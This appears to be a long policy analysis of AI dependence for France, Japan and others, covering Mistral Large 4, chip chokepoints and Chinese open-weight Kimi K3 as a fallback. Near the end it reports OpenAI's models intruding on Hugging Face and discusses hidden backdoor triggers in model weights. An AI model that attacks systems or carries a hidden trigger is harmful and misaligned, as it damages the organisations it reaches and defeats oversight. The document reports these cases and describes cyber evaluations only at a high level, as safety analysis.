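The table shows why an order like the one in June 2026 would affect Large 4 and Fable 5 so differently. A hospital with a copy of Large 4 on its own machines could keep using it indefinitely. One that used the model through an American cloud company might lose the service, but it could move the same model to another host. Mistral also offers a European service that it runs under European law and without other digital providers.

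Running a private copy of Large 4 takes several of the largest AI chips, because its parameters (also called weights) number about 1.05 trillion and fill about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. The model uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but the rest must stay in memory too because the next token may need different ones. Few hospitals would want to buy and maintain such a machine, so most would share one or pay a hosting company. Maier reports that any company offering Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. A French hospital that relies on a French host would therefore still depend on Mistral's terms, but it could take a dispute to a French or other European court.

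France has made least progress on chips. By refusing an export licence, the US government could stop Mistral from buying the next generation of Nvidia chips, though it couldn't switch off the ones already in Bruyères-le-Châtel. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so Mistral would fall behind quickly, although its existing customers would notice very little. ASML's investment doesn't solve this, because ASML makes machines for chip factories and Mistral needs finished chips.

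### What nuclear power changes

France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors run by the state-owned company EDF. In 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, according to RTE, the grid operator. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the surplus would supply about ten. Many countries that want large data centres have to build power stations first. EDF has offered developers sites that already have a grid connection, which can save years.

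France's electricity surplus is smaller on cold winter evenings, when homes use a lot of electric heating. France also imports its uranium, though it can stockpile nuclear fuel for much longer than gas.

Cheap power does much less to reduce the cost of a model. Large 4's training cluster draws 10 megawatts, according to Nolan, so two months of training would use about 14,600 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of €70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about €1 million, and halving the price would save Mistral about €500,000. Building a 10-megawatt data centre at the usual price costs around $380 million, mostly for chips. Nuclear power helps France attract data centres, but what they run still depends on who can buy the chips.

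In May 2025 Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, announced the biggest planned site, a campus near Paris of up to 1.4 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt it would cost about $53 billion, more than eleven times the cost of Mistral's own building programme. France's contribution is largely the land and the power, while much of the capital would come from Abu Dhabi and the chips from Nvidia. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they can contribute to AI.

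Whether the campus reduces French dependence will depend on who rents it. If an American company rented the whole site for its own models, France would gain jobs and taxes but no independent capability. The French AI and Digital Council wants Europe to have enough compute for its own alternatives and warns against channelling all of it to American companies. A contract that reserves part of the campus for Mistral or public researchers would reduce dependence more than another hundred megawatts would.

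### Who has moved to Mistral

Mistral says more than 125 large companies use its products, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. ASML's staff describe AI agents that check code for defects before it reaches customers, according to VentureBeat. The shipping company CMA CGM and the carmaker BMW are also Mistral customers. But companies this large usually buy from several AI suppliers, so they may still use American ones. ASML is also a large shareholder in Mistral, so its use of the products is weaker evidence of demand.

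Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. Stock has a commercial interest in saying this, but the June withdrawal gave customers good reason to ask for it. Price was a poor reason to switch when Large 4 first appeared. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the running cost the model's biggest flaw, and Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open-weight models of similar ability. The October release uses fewer tokens, which should have narrowed that difference.

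In government, the armed forces ministry has gone furthest. In January 2026 it announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and several public research bodies order Mistral's models. Framework agreements set the terms for later orders, so this one doesn't show how many people use the models.

France's health data shows how long it can take to leave an American supplier. In 2019 France put the Health Data Hub, its national database for medical research, on Microsoft's cloud. Critics objected that American authorities could demand the data, and in 2020 the health minister promised to move the database within two years. It was still on Microsoft's cloud in mid-2025.

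The Health Data Hub could have left Microsoft without any advance in French AI. It needed a host with the right security certificates and comparable tools, and then had to transfer the data and rebuild the surrounding software. Changing the model behind a simple chatbot is much easier, because staff can test a new model on old questions and switch when its answers are good enough. The main difficulty in leaving an American supplier is therefore often replacing the systems around the model, and Mistral can reduce only part of that difficulty.

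### Europe's pooled investment

France can't pay for a frontier programme alone, so its government also wants the European Union to share the cost. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said there that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) for about €30 billion. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

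The whole €30 billion plan (about $35 billion) will take several years and costs less than the close to $40 billion that one American company, Anthropic, is spending on compute each year. Chatham House put an earlier €20 billion European computing programme at about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, an American data-centre project.

If the plan's money were divided equally, each site would get about $5 billion. That would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give, far more than Mistral's 3,800. If the sites were running today, a European laboratory with exclusive use of one could train a model of typical frontier scale. By 2030, however, the leading machine may have two million chips if past trends hold. All seven European sites together would have about 700,000, and linking distant sites for a single training run is difficult. Spreading the money over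 seven sites makes it easier for governments to agree, but one or two larger sites would be better for training a frontier model.

A more ambitious blueprint from the EU's special envoy for industrial AI would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, according to EUbusiness in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026). Epoch AI estimated that the United States and China together had about 90% in 2025, which left Europe with at most about 10%.

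Suppose Europe's share is now 5%, and the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as chip sales. To reach 15% in four years, Europe's capacity would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year (2.5 × 3^¼), to nearly 120 times today's level. Seven gigafactories won't be enough. Because the target is based on where machines are located, American cloud companies could help Europe meet it by building data centres there, but this could leave Europe more dependent than before.

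Electron Libre's *Fable 5* argued in June that Europe had plenty of plans and rhetoric but lacked technological results. Mistral's Large 4 partly answers that criticism, since the company trained it on a small cluster and released it within months. The larger sums of public money are still mostly at the planning stage.

### Where a weaker model is good enough

One view is that a somewhat weaker model under French or European law is good enough for most public work. The French state's everyday uses of AI include summarising case files, drafting letters, translating documents and finding the right rule for a benefits claim. An official usually checks the result, and mistakes are fairly easy to correct. The information is often confidential, so control over the system matters more than a small difference in ability. The Intelligence Index also overstates the gap for this kind of work, because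 a quarter of the score comes from science tasks, including research-level physics, which town halls don't need.

The other view is that lagging behind the frontier harms industry and security too much. The French AI and Digital Council wants France and Europe to build their own frontier research capability and to attract engineers from abroad. Software is the best example of the harm. Based on the FrontierCode scores above, the American model Opus 5.5 would complete 46 of 100 coding jobs to a maintainer's satisfaction and the French model Large 4 about 20, and engineers would have to finish or redo the rest. The comparison is rough because the test setups differed. A French software company that used only Large 4 would struggle to match a competitor with Opus 5.5.

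These views conflict less than they seem to. A tax office can use Large 4 for letters while Airbus uses an American model for its software, and the tax office's choice does not disadvantage Airbus. The lag becomes a problem if the government requires companies to buy French AI or if Washington cuts off access to American models. France should therefore prefer its own model for confidential routine work and let companies choose freely for difficult engineering and research. The harder question is whether to spend public money on catching up with the frontier or on moving more public services to existing European models. At present budgets, the second would reduce dependence sooner.

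The best model for security work depends on the task. Searching for unknown flaws in a bank's or ministry's code requires the strongest model available, which is American. Large 4 is a good choice for incident response, which needs a model that won't refuse or become unavailable halfway through. Some military and intelligence work is too secret to send to any foreign provider, so the practical alternative to a French model may be no model. In these cases, even if Large 4 is much weaker than Opus 5.5, that is a weak reason not to use it.

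Mistral also gives everyone else a fallback. An engineering firm that normally uses Opus 5.5 could keep Large 4 installed and test it on real work every few months. If another order from Washington cut off access to the American models, the firm could keep working with Large 4, though FrontierCode scores suggest that model would complete fewer than half of the coding tasks that Opus 5.5 could.

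## Japan: a shrinking workforce and a place in the chip supply chain

Japan will have about four million fewer people in work in 2040 than in 2022, so it has more use than most countries for machines that can do their work. Like Britain, it gets its best AI from American companies, and it already spends heavily on foreign digital services. But Japan makes materials and equipment that chip factories around the world can't easily do without, and some analysts think it should trade them for access to frontier models.

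### Too few workers, too many clerks

The economy ministry, METI, expects the number of people in work to fall from 67 million to 63 million over those 18 years. Its employment forecast for 2040, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), finds no large overall shortage of workers, because AI, robots and better training would replace the work of about two million people. But many workers would be in the wrong occupations.

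| Occupation | Workers in 2022 | Needed in 2040 | Available in 2040 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 14.6m | 10.4m | 14.8m | 4.4m too many |
| Specialists who put AI and robots to use | 2.4m | 7.8m | 4.4m | 3.4m too few |
| Factory, construction, service and similar workers | 36.4m | 32.8m | 30.2m | 2.6m too few |

The surplus clerks also don't live where workers are needed. Greater Tokyo would have 1.9 million more workers than it needs, while Hokkaido and Tohoku, in the north, would be short by more than 900,000.

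AI is best at work for which Japan already has enough people. If AI advances faster than METI's main forecast assumes, Japan would need only 6.8 million clerks, and the surplus of clerks would grow to about eight million if supply didn't change. Demand for health and care assistants would fall only from about 610,000 to 520,000. In 2025, job centres had about four vacancies per applicant in care work, but fewer than one for every two applicants in general office work. *Service Shortages to Dent Japan FY '40 GDP by 76 T. Yen* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports a METI projection that a lack of care, shops and other essential services in depopulated areas could cost Japan ¥76 trillion of GDP in fiscal 2040.

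METI's totals are scenarios built on government targets, including ¥200 trillion of domestic investment a year by 2040. An older forecast by the Recruit Works Institute put the labour shortage at 11 million in 2040, even with little economic growth. Assumptions about AI vary as much as these totals. Dai-ichi Life Research Institute's *人口減少時代の未来設計図* (2026) assumes that software could eventually replace 25% of work and robots another 15%, but the institute chose those averages after reading earlier studies and did not estimate them itself. The mismatch between supply and demand for clerks and care workers is more believable than any of the totals because it already appears in job vacancies.

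### Who might lose

Japan shows little sign of AI job losses so far. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* finds no clear evidence that AI is significantly reducing the number of jobs, and suggests that labour shortages and long-term employment may leave Japanese workers better protected than workers elsewhere. About 98% of university graduates who wanted a job had one in April 2025.

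Long-term employment mostly protects people who already have permanent jobs. A Japanese company with too many clerks will usually move them to other work and wait for some to retire. It can save money sooner by hiring fewer graduates or not renewing temporary contracts. The OECD found that AI users with low incomes or non-regular jobs worried more about job losses. King's College London found that job postings fell more where dismissal is harder, which also points to a risk for young Japanese.

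That risk depends a lot on what people study. METI expects that in 2040 Japan will have about 760,000 too many humanities and social science graduates and 1.24 million too few science and engineering graduates.

*個人におけるAI利用*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 58.8% of people in the ministry's latest survey had used generative AI, up from 26.7% a year earlier. Excluding teenagers aged 15 to 19, whom the new survey added, the figure is 52.2%, still almost double, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). The 1,236 Japanese respondents came from an online panel, so the survey probably overstates use in the whole population.

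MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) reports that 86.4% of companies used generative AI in 2025, up from 55.2% in the previous report. But only 68.9% of respondents in the communications ministry's *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* said their company had a policy of using it, a smaller share than in the United States, Germany or China. Some employees have apparently started using AI before management decided how it should be used.

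### What the digital deficit counts

Most of this AI is foreign, so using it adds to Japan's "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan's payments to foreigners for digital services exceed its earnings from selling such services abroad. Official statistics don't report this figure, so analysts add up three categories. *Japan’s Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns* explains what the categories contain, and Kugo (2026), in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, calculates the 2025 balances from official data.

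| Category | Main digital items | Deficit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and management consulting | Online advertising | ¥2.5tn |
| Telecoms, computer and information services | Cloud computing, AI services such as ChatGPT | ¥2.4tn |
| Copyright royalties (the remainder) | Operating systems, music, video | About ¥1.8tn |
| Total | | ¥6.7tn |

The Japan Times (2025) reported that the deficit more than tripled between 2014 and 2024, but narrowed slightly in 2025 as Japan sold more computer and information services abroad. The weak yen explains part of the earlier growth. METI found that Japan's imports of telecoms, computer and information services had risen in yen since 2021 but stayed flat in dollars.

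No official figure shows how much of the deficit is AI, but the amount is probably still small. Japan's Ministry of Finance's *Balance of Payments for 2025 F.Y. (Preliminary)* (2026) puts payments for all telecoms, computer and information services at ¥4.64 trillion in the year to March 2026, only ¥147 billion more than the year before. AI can't have added much more than that unless spending on other services fell or some AI payments were recorded in another category. Hong (2026), in *해외 AI·OTT 사용 늘자⋯지식서비스 무역 8.9조 적자*, reported that a South Korean central bank official similarly said the country's AI payments abroad were not large but were growing very fast, and that card spending in the category that includes AI had doubled in a year.

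If 30 million Japanese people subscribed to foreign AI services at ¥3,000 a month, they would pay ¥1.08 trillion a year and increase the digital deficit by about 16%. Companies that give whole jobs to AI agents would pay much more per worker.

Japan can afford its digital deficit. Its tourism surplus in 2025 was the same size, ¥6.7 trillion, and METI's *経常収支及び対内外直接投資の動向* reports a surplus of ¥41.8 trillion in investment and other primary income. But much of that income stays with Japanese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so it does little to support the yen. A weak yen makes AI priced in dollars more expensive in Japan.

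### When a bigger deficit is a good bargain

Japan can gain from AI even as it pays more for it. Suppose an employee costs ¥3,000 an hour and an AI subscription costs ¥3,000 a month. The subscription pays for itself if it saves one hour a month. If the 30 million subscribers each saved two hours a month, the time would be worth ¥2.16 trillion a year. The digital deficit would grow by ¥1.08 trillion, and Japan would still be ¥1.08 trillion better off. (The hourly cost and the hours saved are invented.)

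This works only if people put the saved hours to use. A care home that is short of staff will use them immediately, but a Tokyo head office with too many clerks may not.

Exporters may also gain. CSIS's *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan* draws on surveys in which Japanese exporters described imported digital services as critical to their competitiveness. The surveys report companies' opinions and do not measure how much these services increase exports, but they are a good reason not to tax or restrict foreign AI merely to improve the trade balance.

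In *デジタル経済レポートの概要と現場に求められるアクション*, Tsuda (2025), who led METI's work on the digital economy, treats the deficit as a symptom of a more serious shift, in which software becomes more important than the hardware it runs on. Japanese carmakers now compete with Tesla and China's BYD on software. If the shift continues, Japan could lose far more in car exports than it pays for chatbots.

### SoftBank, OpenAI and Japanese models

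Japan's closest link to a frontier developer is SoftBank, a Tokyo investment and telecoms group. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total to about $65 billion and its stake to about 13%. The two companies also have a joint venture that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses. SoftBank said in 2025 that its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. At ¥150 to the dollar, that is ¥450 billion, or about 7% of Japan's digital deficit, though some of the group's companies are outside Japan.

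SoftBank's stake in OpenAI returns some of the money. If OpenAI earned ¥100 of profit from Japanese customers, about ¥13 would belong to SoftBank's shareholders. But the stake gives Japan no right to the models, and it made no visible difference when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

The government is funding domestic alternatives to foreign AI. In December 2025 the cabinet approved Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which supports domestic models and the collection of Japanese-language and industrial data to train them. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 included about ¥390 billion for domestic models, data and AI that controls robots and other machines, which is as much as Anthropic spends on compute in three or four weeks.

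Most of the Japanese models so far are small. NTT's tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025, has 30 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth as many as Mistral's Large 4, and runs on a single AI chip. A hospital or town hall can therefore keep it on its own premises and use it for confidential documents. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, and SoftBank have also trained models. ELYZA, which belongs to the telecoms company KDDI, saved time by adapting Meta's Llama. Chatham House prefers foreign open models to closed ones but warns that even open ones can leave a country dependent. ELYZA, for example, can't count on getting the next version of Llama.

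Large 4 scores highest on the Intelligence Index among models from outside the United States and China, so the Japanese models must be weaker. They are a reasonable fallback for letters, summaries and customer service in Japanese, but Japan's largest banks still wanted Mythos to search their software for flaws.

Japan may do better with AI for robots, where its manufacturers have factory data that American laboratories lack. Even there, the Noetra consortium will depend on Nvidia processors.

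### What Japan supplies to chip factories

Japanese companies make few advanced AI chips, but they dominate the markets for several of the materials and machines needed to make them. The shares below are rough industry estimates from the first half of the 2020s.

| Product | What it does | Main Japanese suppliers | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Discs on which factories make chips | Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumco | About half |
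| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About 90%, and nearly all of the most advanced kind |
| Coating and developing machines | Apply the photoresist and develop the pattern | Tokyo Electron | About 90% |
| Inspection machines for the most advanced masks | Find defects in the pattern before printing | Lasertec | Nearly all |
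| Build-up film | Insulates the wiring beneath a processor | Ajinomoto | Over 90% |

The AI boom makes these companies more valuable. Exports of semiconductors to Asia, along with cars, helped Japan reach a record current account surplus in the first half of 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Current Account Surplus Hits 1st-Half Record* (2026).

### Whether Japan could use this as leverage

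Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that middle powers should not try to build frontier models. Instead, they should become strong in something whose scarcity limits the benefits of AI as intelligence gets cheaper, then trade it for access to models, chips and protection. Leicht's examples are the Netherlands and Taiwan for chip supplies, and Japan for robotics and industrial capacity. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also consider supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every future.

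If Japan stopped selling photoresist, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, although they did not cause the dispute. The shortage would affect Nvidia and the American AI companies later. Japan would lose export income at once, and the shortage would later affect it too, because it buys Nvidia's chips for its own data centres. Stopping sales of machines would take even longer to have an effect, because those already in factories would keep working until they needed parts.

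Japan tried something similar in July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour. It tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Japan said the reason was security. South Korean manufacturers kept their factories running by drawing on stocks, buying some photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium and helping local firms make hydrogen fluoride. By 2020 South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan had fallen by more than four-fifths. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and South Korea still bought most of it from Japan. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after relations improved.

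A threat to halt supplies would therefore be strongest for advanced photoresist, because a chipmaker may need a year or more to test a substitute and can't store photoresist for years. But making the threat would give every customer a reason to start testing substitutes. A halt would also take effect too slowly in a dispute like the one in June 2026, which ended in eighteen days, probably before any customer would have run out.

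Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, so an open threat is hard to imagine. It has instead used its position in the chip supply chain to support Washington. In 2023, after the United States pressed it to help restrict China, Japan began to require licences for exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. It benefited from cooperating in December 2024, when Washington extended its own controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar rules.

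No public record shows Japan trading chip supplies for access to an AI model, whether Mythos or through OpenAI's cyber scheme. Private talks may have included chips, but the June order made no exception for Japan.

The Netherlands didn't get an exemption either, although it has the strongest chokepoint of all. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. But it makes their light source, a crucial part, in California, and the Dutch government has kept the machines from China largely at American urging. Since ASML's monopoly didn't secure an exemption, Japan's smaller ones probably wouldn't either. However, the Dutch apparently never threatened to use that monopoly, so what happened in June shows only that owning a chokepoint doesn't automatically bring access.

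Leicht's argument is a better case for being useful to the United States than for making threats. If AI multiplies what factories can produce, the United States gains from having allies with many good factories, and has a reason to let them use its models. Japan could offer reliable supplies, joint work on robots or priority deliveries in a shortage in return for guaranteed access to those models. It made a similar bargain in 2025, when it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a deal for lower tariffs.

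Such an offer depends on Japan having the workers to keep its factories strong. METI estimates that a new ¥1.5 trillion chip plant needs about 10,000 people to run and supply it, including 3,700 production workers and 2,600 professionals. It forecasts that in 2040 Japanese manufacturing will be short of about two million production workers and 1.25 million specialists in AI and robots.

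## Kimi K3: Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

A country that can't get guaranteed access to American models can download Chinese ones. On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the US government cut off access to Fable 5, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 on many tests of coding and office work. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, so any government with suitable machines can keep a copy that nobody can withdraw. But K3 is much weaker at cyber work than the best American models, and the US and Chinese governments can both affect whether it has successors.

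### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded copy

A provider can cut off an API customer because every request goes to machines the provider controls. A downloaded model is a set of files on the user's own disks and can run without a connection to Moonshot or the internet. AISI adds that a provider can't alter or retire such a copy, which matters because companies often drop old models for ordinary business reasons.

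The licence still restricts who can sell access to K3. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Moonshot lets developers download, run and adapt K3 freely for research and for their own products. But a company with annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3 as a cloud service. In the view of the technology newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform exceeds that threshold. A finance ministry could therefore run K3 on its own machines without Moonshot's consent, but a large French hosting company would need that consent to offer it to customers.

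Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, was less restrictive. The July 2025 licence, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), only required the largest commercial users to display the model's name.

### What it takes to run K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Kimi K3's published files take up 1,561 gigabytes, which is about 25 gigabytes too large for eight Nvidia B200 chips (192 gigabytes each, 1,536 in total), according to Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips. The files are this large because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits. Even if the model fitted, there would be no memory left for users' conversations.

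*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives two practical minimum setups for running Kimi K3. One is a single machine with eight B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, and the other is sixteen B200s. According to Hyperstack, another rental company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely connected chips because the model runs more efficiently that way.

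The smallest installation serves few people at once. Lambda, which also rents out chips, tested sixteen B200s with 32 requests at a time, each containing a document of several thousand words. Each user waited about nine seconds for an answer to begin and then got about seven words a second. That is fine for someone reading a summary, but slow for an AI agent writing a large program.

A national installation would be fairly cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster prices work out at $30,000–50,000 per chip. The table below assumes that capacity grows in proportion to the number of chips and that each official has a request running 2% of the time, an invented figure.

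| Installation | Chips | Requests at once | Officials served | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest with B200 chips | 16 | 32 | 1,600 | $0.5–0.8m |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum | 64 | 128 | 6,400 | $1.9–3.2m |
| A large civil service | 5,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | $150–250m |

The estimates for the small installations are probably too low, since a ministry buying 64 of the newest chips will pay more per chip than a company buying 100,000. It would also want a second site and staff for both. Two 64-chip sites at the higher price and twelve engineers at $200,000 each would cost $8.8 million in the first year, excluding electricity and buildings. Even several times that would be a small sum for a country like Britain or Japan, though the chips would still come from American companies.

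Renting is an alternative. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. But that was a "spot" price, which usually means the rental company can take the machines back at short notice, and a fallback has to be available in an emergency.

Running a private copy of K3 doesn't necessarily save money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Moonshot's API price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the traffic in Lambda's test would cost about $29 an hour. If Hyperstack's machines handled about the same traffic, running K3 privately would cost more than twice as much as using Moonshot's API. For the extra money, the operator gets control of the model and avoids sending confidential documents to a Chinese company.

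### How K3 compares with American models

For ordinary work, K3 is a good substitute. These scores come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, though independent testers produced some of them.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Professional office tasks (GDPval-AA v2) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |
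| Hard academic questions, without tools (HLE) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

Opus 4.8 is the most useful comparison because Anthropic's foreign customers had to go back to it in June. K3 beats it at programming and office work, so if K3 had existed a month earlier, a company in Lyon would have been better off using it.

Cyber work is different. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 a few days before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used only two sets of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

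The first was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is given the flaw and must turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyber work in June. But K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

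The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide.

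The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' abilities fairly, but they overstate what an ordinary customer loses by using K3. A security analyst may get more help from K3 when the public American model refuses to answer.

The security company Irregular also tested K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models. K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, a harder set of challenges, but produced no verified solutions.

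Stronger open-weight models have appeared since. In September Xiaomi took the lead with MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Franzen, 2026, *Better than DeepSeek*). In early November Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro is well ahead of Mistral's Large 4 but behind the best American models. Like K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so machines bought for K3 could probably run it. The joint assessment does not cover K3.1 Pro, and the model's better general scores don't show how much better it is at cyber work.

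### What defenders and attackers each gain

Defenders can use K3 without anyone's approval. India's payments body, for example, could use it to examine suspicious code on servers in India, without waiting for a joint review by Anthropic and the US government or sending data abroad. In July, an open-weight model helped Hugging Face fight off the intrusion by OpenAI's models.

Attackers can use K3 too. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic decided not to sell the model. By the end of July, anyone could download K3, which had completed it in one of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has a foothold. Many town councils and clinics have such networks.

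The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and improve safeguards later. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. K3's size provides a little protection, since few criminals own sixteen B200s, but they can rent machines by the hour or buy access from a host that doesn't vet its customers.

I think K3's release helps organisations that have competent security staff but no access to the restricted American models, including many banks and ministries in middle powers. It hurts organisations without such staff, because they won't use K3 to find their own security flaws and attackers might.

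### Why a cheap older model may not be enough

The best argument for relying on open-weight models is that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

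For routine work such as benefits letters, this solves much of the problem, because the letters don't get harder to write each year.

The ability a cyber defender needs rises as attackers improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank's software has 100 serious flaws. The bank's older model finds 60, and the bank fixes them all. An attacker's newer model can find 85, including those 60, which leaves 25 flaws the attacker can use. The bank could run its model ten times as often for the same money next year, but that won't help much if the model isn't capable of finding those 25 flaws.

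AISI's Zero Energy network shows how suddenly this can happen: GPT-6 Astra solved it reliably, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A defender using the older model would probably not have found the route in, however much they spent.

If a bank runs K3 first and patches what it finds, a criminal who also relies on K3 has no advantage over it, but a foreign intelligence service with a better model does. A bank should therefore use K3 for routine checks and still try to get access to a restricted American model for its most important systems.

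### What Washington and Beijing can still do

Lewis, writing for CEPA after the June withdrawal, argued that open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. No government can delete every copy of the files, but governments can make the models harder to use legally and slow down the companies that train them.

Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement in October. They write that it is unclear whether the order also covers models that other companies adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on their output. A European software company that builds on DeepSeek and sells to American agencies would need to know whether the order covers its products. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was already on a US list that restricts its access to American technology.

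China is also considering controls. Its commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Open-source technology would get approval automatically, so Brand and Lambert think the alarm about the proposal was overblown. They also report a suggestion that the ministry mainly wants to prevent foreign takeovers of Chinese AI companies. But the government could later end automatic approval. Woodward and Rogoyski say Beijing might change its mind if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

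A shortage of computing power is a more immediate problem. According to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had too few machines to serve them. Krywko suggests this is one reason to publish the weights, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines.

Chinese companies have also avoided US controls on chip exports to China by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside the country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November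 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips outside China.

This would make the fallback more out of date. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the American frontier at release, which is within the range AISI found for open-weight models on cyber tasks. Moonshot's users would then be at most 11 months behind if it releases a model every six months, and up to 17 months behind if it releases one a year. They could switch to a model from Xiaomi or DeepSeek in the meantime, but the rule applies to other Chinese developers too.

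### Security and political bias

Running a Chinese model domestically keeps the questions and answers out of China, but doesn't make the model trustworthy. One risk, which is easy to check, is that vLLM's command for starting K3 includes a setting that lets the program run code supplied with the model. A ministry should therefore read that code first and keep the machine off the internet.

Nobody can tell how Kimi K3 will behave by reading its 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer could in principle train a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase. There is no public evidence that Moonshot has done this, or that the developers of closed American models have, though outsiders can't examine the weights of those models at all.

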